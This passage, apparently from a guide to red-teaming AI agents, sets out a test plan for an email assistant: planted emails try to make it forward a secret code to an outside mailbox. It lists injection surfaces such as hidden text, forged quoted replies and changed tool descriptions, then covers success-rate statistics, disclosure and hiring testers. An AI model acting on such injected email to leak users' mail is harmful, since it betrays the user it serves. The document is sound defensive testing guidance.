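Building an automated attacker may also require this expertise. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, and according to Wang and colleagues, the resulting attackers often do poorly against models they did not train on. OpenAI's GPT-Red avoids this problem by training against many defenders, which few other organisations could afford. TrajRed also requires training, but PIMiner does not change any model's weights. It consists of ordinary scripts that start separate sessions of a commercial coding agent and pass files between them, so a team of good programmers could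 build something similar.

A company that buys both its model and its filter as closed services has less use for a machine-learning researcher. It would probably gain more from another security engineer or someone who knows its customers' paperwork.

### A test plan for the inbox assistant

The assistant from the earlier example reads, sends and forwards mail with its user's login. Its red team first decides what harm to test for, which here is private mail reaching an outsider. The testers create an account, put a message containing an invented password-reset code in its mailbox, and open a second mailbox outside the company. An attack succeeds if the code arrives in the outside mailbox, which a program can check.

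The testers then list the text that the assistant reads.

| Text in the context | Who can write it | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, body and sender's display name | Anyone with an email address | Whether the model sees a difference between the company's own staff and strangers |
| Text hidden by colour, size or position | Anyone with an email address | Whether the mail tool removes it |
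| Earlier messages quoted in a reply | The latest sender, who can alter or invent them | Whether the tool compares them with the originals |
| Attachments and calendar invitations | Anyone with an email address | Whether the assistant opens them unasked |
| Descriptions of the mail tools | Whoever runs the tool server | Whether anyone notices when they change |

Before attacking the model, the testers call the forwarding tool themselves, using the test user's login and the outside address. If the server sends the message without further checks, only the model can prevent a stranger's email from causing the user's mail to be forwarded. If the server asks for confirmation, the testers check that the confirmation box shows the recipient's address, because otherwise the user can't tell where the mail is going. They also check whether the summary window loads images from outside servers, since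 those requests could leak the code too.

They also need two control runs. In one, the user directly asks the assistant to forward the message, to confirm that it can. If it can't, a failed attack shows nothing about its resistance. In the other, the assistant handles a normal inbox with no attack. Repeating this run after a fix shows whether the fix has made the assistant worse at its job.

For the main test, the team writes ten emails, each giving a different reason for forwarding the message. One might describe a yearly access review, and another might look like a continuation of the user's earlier request. The team combines each email with five ordinary requests, such as summarising the inbox or finding an invoice, and runs each combination six times, for 300 runs in total. The requests vary because an attacker doesn't choose what the user will ask.

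The team next runs an automated search, starting from the emails that came closest to working, and records how many attempts it took to find the first success. It then reruns the successful email on fresh copies of the inbox, because the best result out of hundreds is partly luck, as the reruns of Arena attacks showed.

After engineers fix what the team found, the team repeats the old attacks and searches for new ones. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues think continual rounds may raise the cost of an attack more than a single round does.

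### What a clean result proves

Suppose none of the 300 runs succeeds. If every run has the same chance p of success and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If no attack succeeds in about 300 runs, the true success rate could still be about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper bound at 95% confidence, so a team would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1%.

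A rate below 1% can still be dangerous. With a 0.5% chance per try, an attacker who makes 500 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

The same assistant would pass all 300 runs of the test about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22), so a company could see a perfect score and release an agent that an attacker who keeps trying would almost certainly break.

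Both calculations assume that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. The 300 runs are not independent, because they use only ten emails. If each email either always worked or never did, the test would amount to ten results, and the upper bound would be about 26% of emails of this kind. Real tests usually fall between these extremes, so the number of different texts matters at least as much as the number of runs.

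The chance of success also changes from try to try. An attacker learns from failures and writes better emails, so the team's ten emails are not a fair sample of later ones. The company may also replace the model, and repeated failures can alert a defender. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries.

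Differences between users can matter even more. Suppose an attacker's email works half the time in 1% of inboxes, perhaps because of how those users phrase their requests, and never in the rest. The average is again 0.5%. An attacker who sends 500 copies to one randomly chosen person has about a 1% chance of success, while one who sends a single copy to each of 500 people has about a 92% chance. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether the risk is to a particular executive or to the company as a whole, so the team should also report how many of its combinations failed at least once.

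### Reporting and disclosure

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that ordinary software flaws are usually reproducible and easy to explain, while a harmful answer from a model may not appear again. An injection report therefore needs the complete text, the model's version and settings, the active safeguards, and the number of attempts and successes. Without these details, a vendor may close the report, as GitHub at first did with Guan's.

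The report should also state how much money and working time the attack required, because an engineer deciding what to fix first will want to know whether it took an afternoon or a month. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's working time.

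At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. A tester therefore has to explain which layer of the system failed. If the tester reports only that the model followed instructions in an email, the engineers may train it to reject that email and leave its forwarding tool unchanged.

Reporting a flaw to another company also takes persistence. Vendors sometimes reject reports, as they did with Shaikh's and Montaruli's, or accept them without issuing a public advisory. Testers who want other users to hear about a flaw should agree on a publication date with the vendor early and decide how much of the attack text to publish.

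### Whom to hire

The Arena is the best available record of how success is spread among attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes five groups of universal templates. Four different people each supplied all the texts in one group, and nine people supplied the fifth. The top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

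Persistence explains the numbers at least as well as rare talent does. If the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes, they made about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else, and their success rate per attempt was no better than average. They may have chosen harder targets, which would hide greater skill. People who succeed early also have more reason to continue.

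The template groups are also weaker evidence than they seem. The organisers found them by looking for successful texts with very similar wording, so one person reusing a text would produce a group. The method would miss two people who had the same idea but worded it differently. The four single-author groups contain only 98 of the 8,648 successful attacks. Still, one of those four people wrote a template that worked in 21 scenarios, and none of the other 463 participants produced a group that worked in even half as many.

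A company hiring red teamers could give candidates a paid trial of several days on agents they haven't seen before. It should judge them on how many different scenarios they break and whether they can adapt an idea to a new one, since a raw count of successes mostly reflects time spent. Hiring several people with different habits is safer than relying on one exceptional person, and a shared library of working templates lets the whole team use one member's rare discovery. The Arena gave participants the injection point and the harmful action, so a good result there doesn't show whether someone can trace who writes to a context or find an exposed server. The trial should test those skills separately.

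Qualifications are so far a poor guide to the skills a red team needs. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed ranged from high-school graduates to PhDs, and their jobs included penetration testing, art, game design and managing inventory at a cannabis farm. By contrast, all 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The difference probably comes from how participants were recruited. Inie and colleagues approached people active in online discussions of jailbreaks, while the later study recruited through published datasets and code, most of which came from universities. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited to the later study agreed to take part.

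Neither interview study measured who was better at the work, and the Arena's organisers did not break down their results by background. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025), which analyses AI red-teaming contests, notes that researchers know little about how people solve such challenges, and provides baseline figures for participation and solving rates. The closest measurement comes from a study by Yu and colleagues, summarised by Inie and colleagues. Its 92 participants had different backgrounds, and those without computing training or expertise in language models could still jailbreak the models. Participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking highly tended to succeed more often. This suggests that practice with the task matters more than a related degree, but the knowledge ratings were self-reported, and the participants attacked chatbots, which doesn't involve tracing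 inputs or checking permissions.
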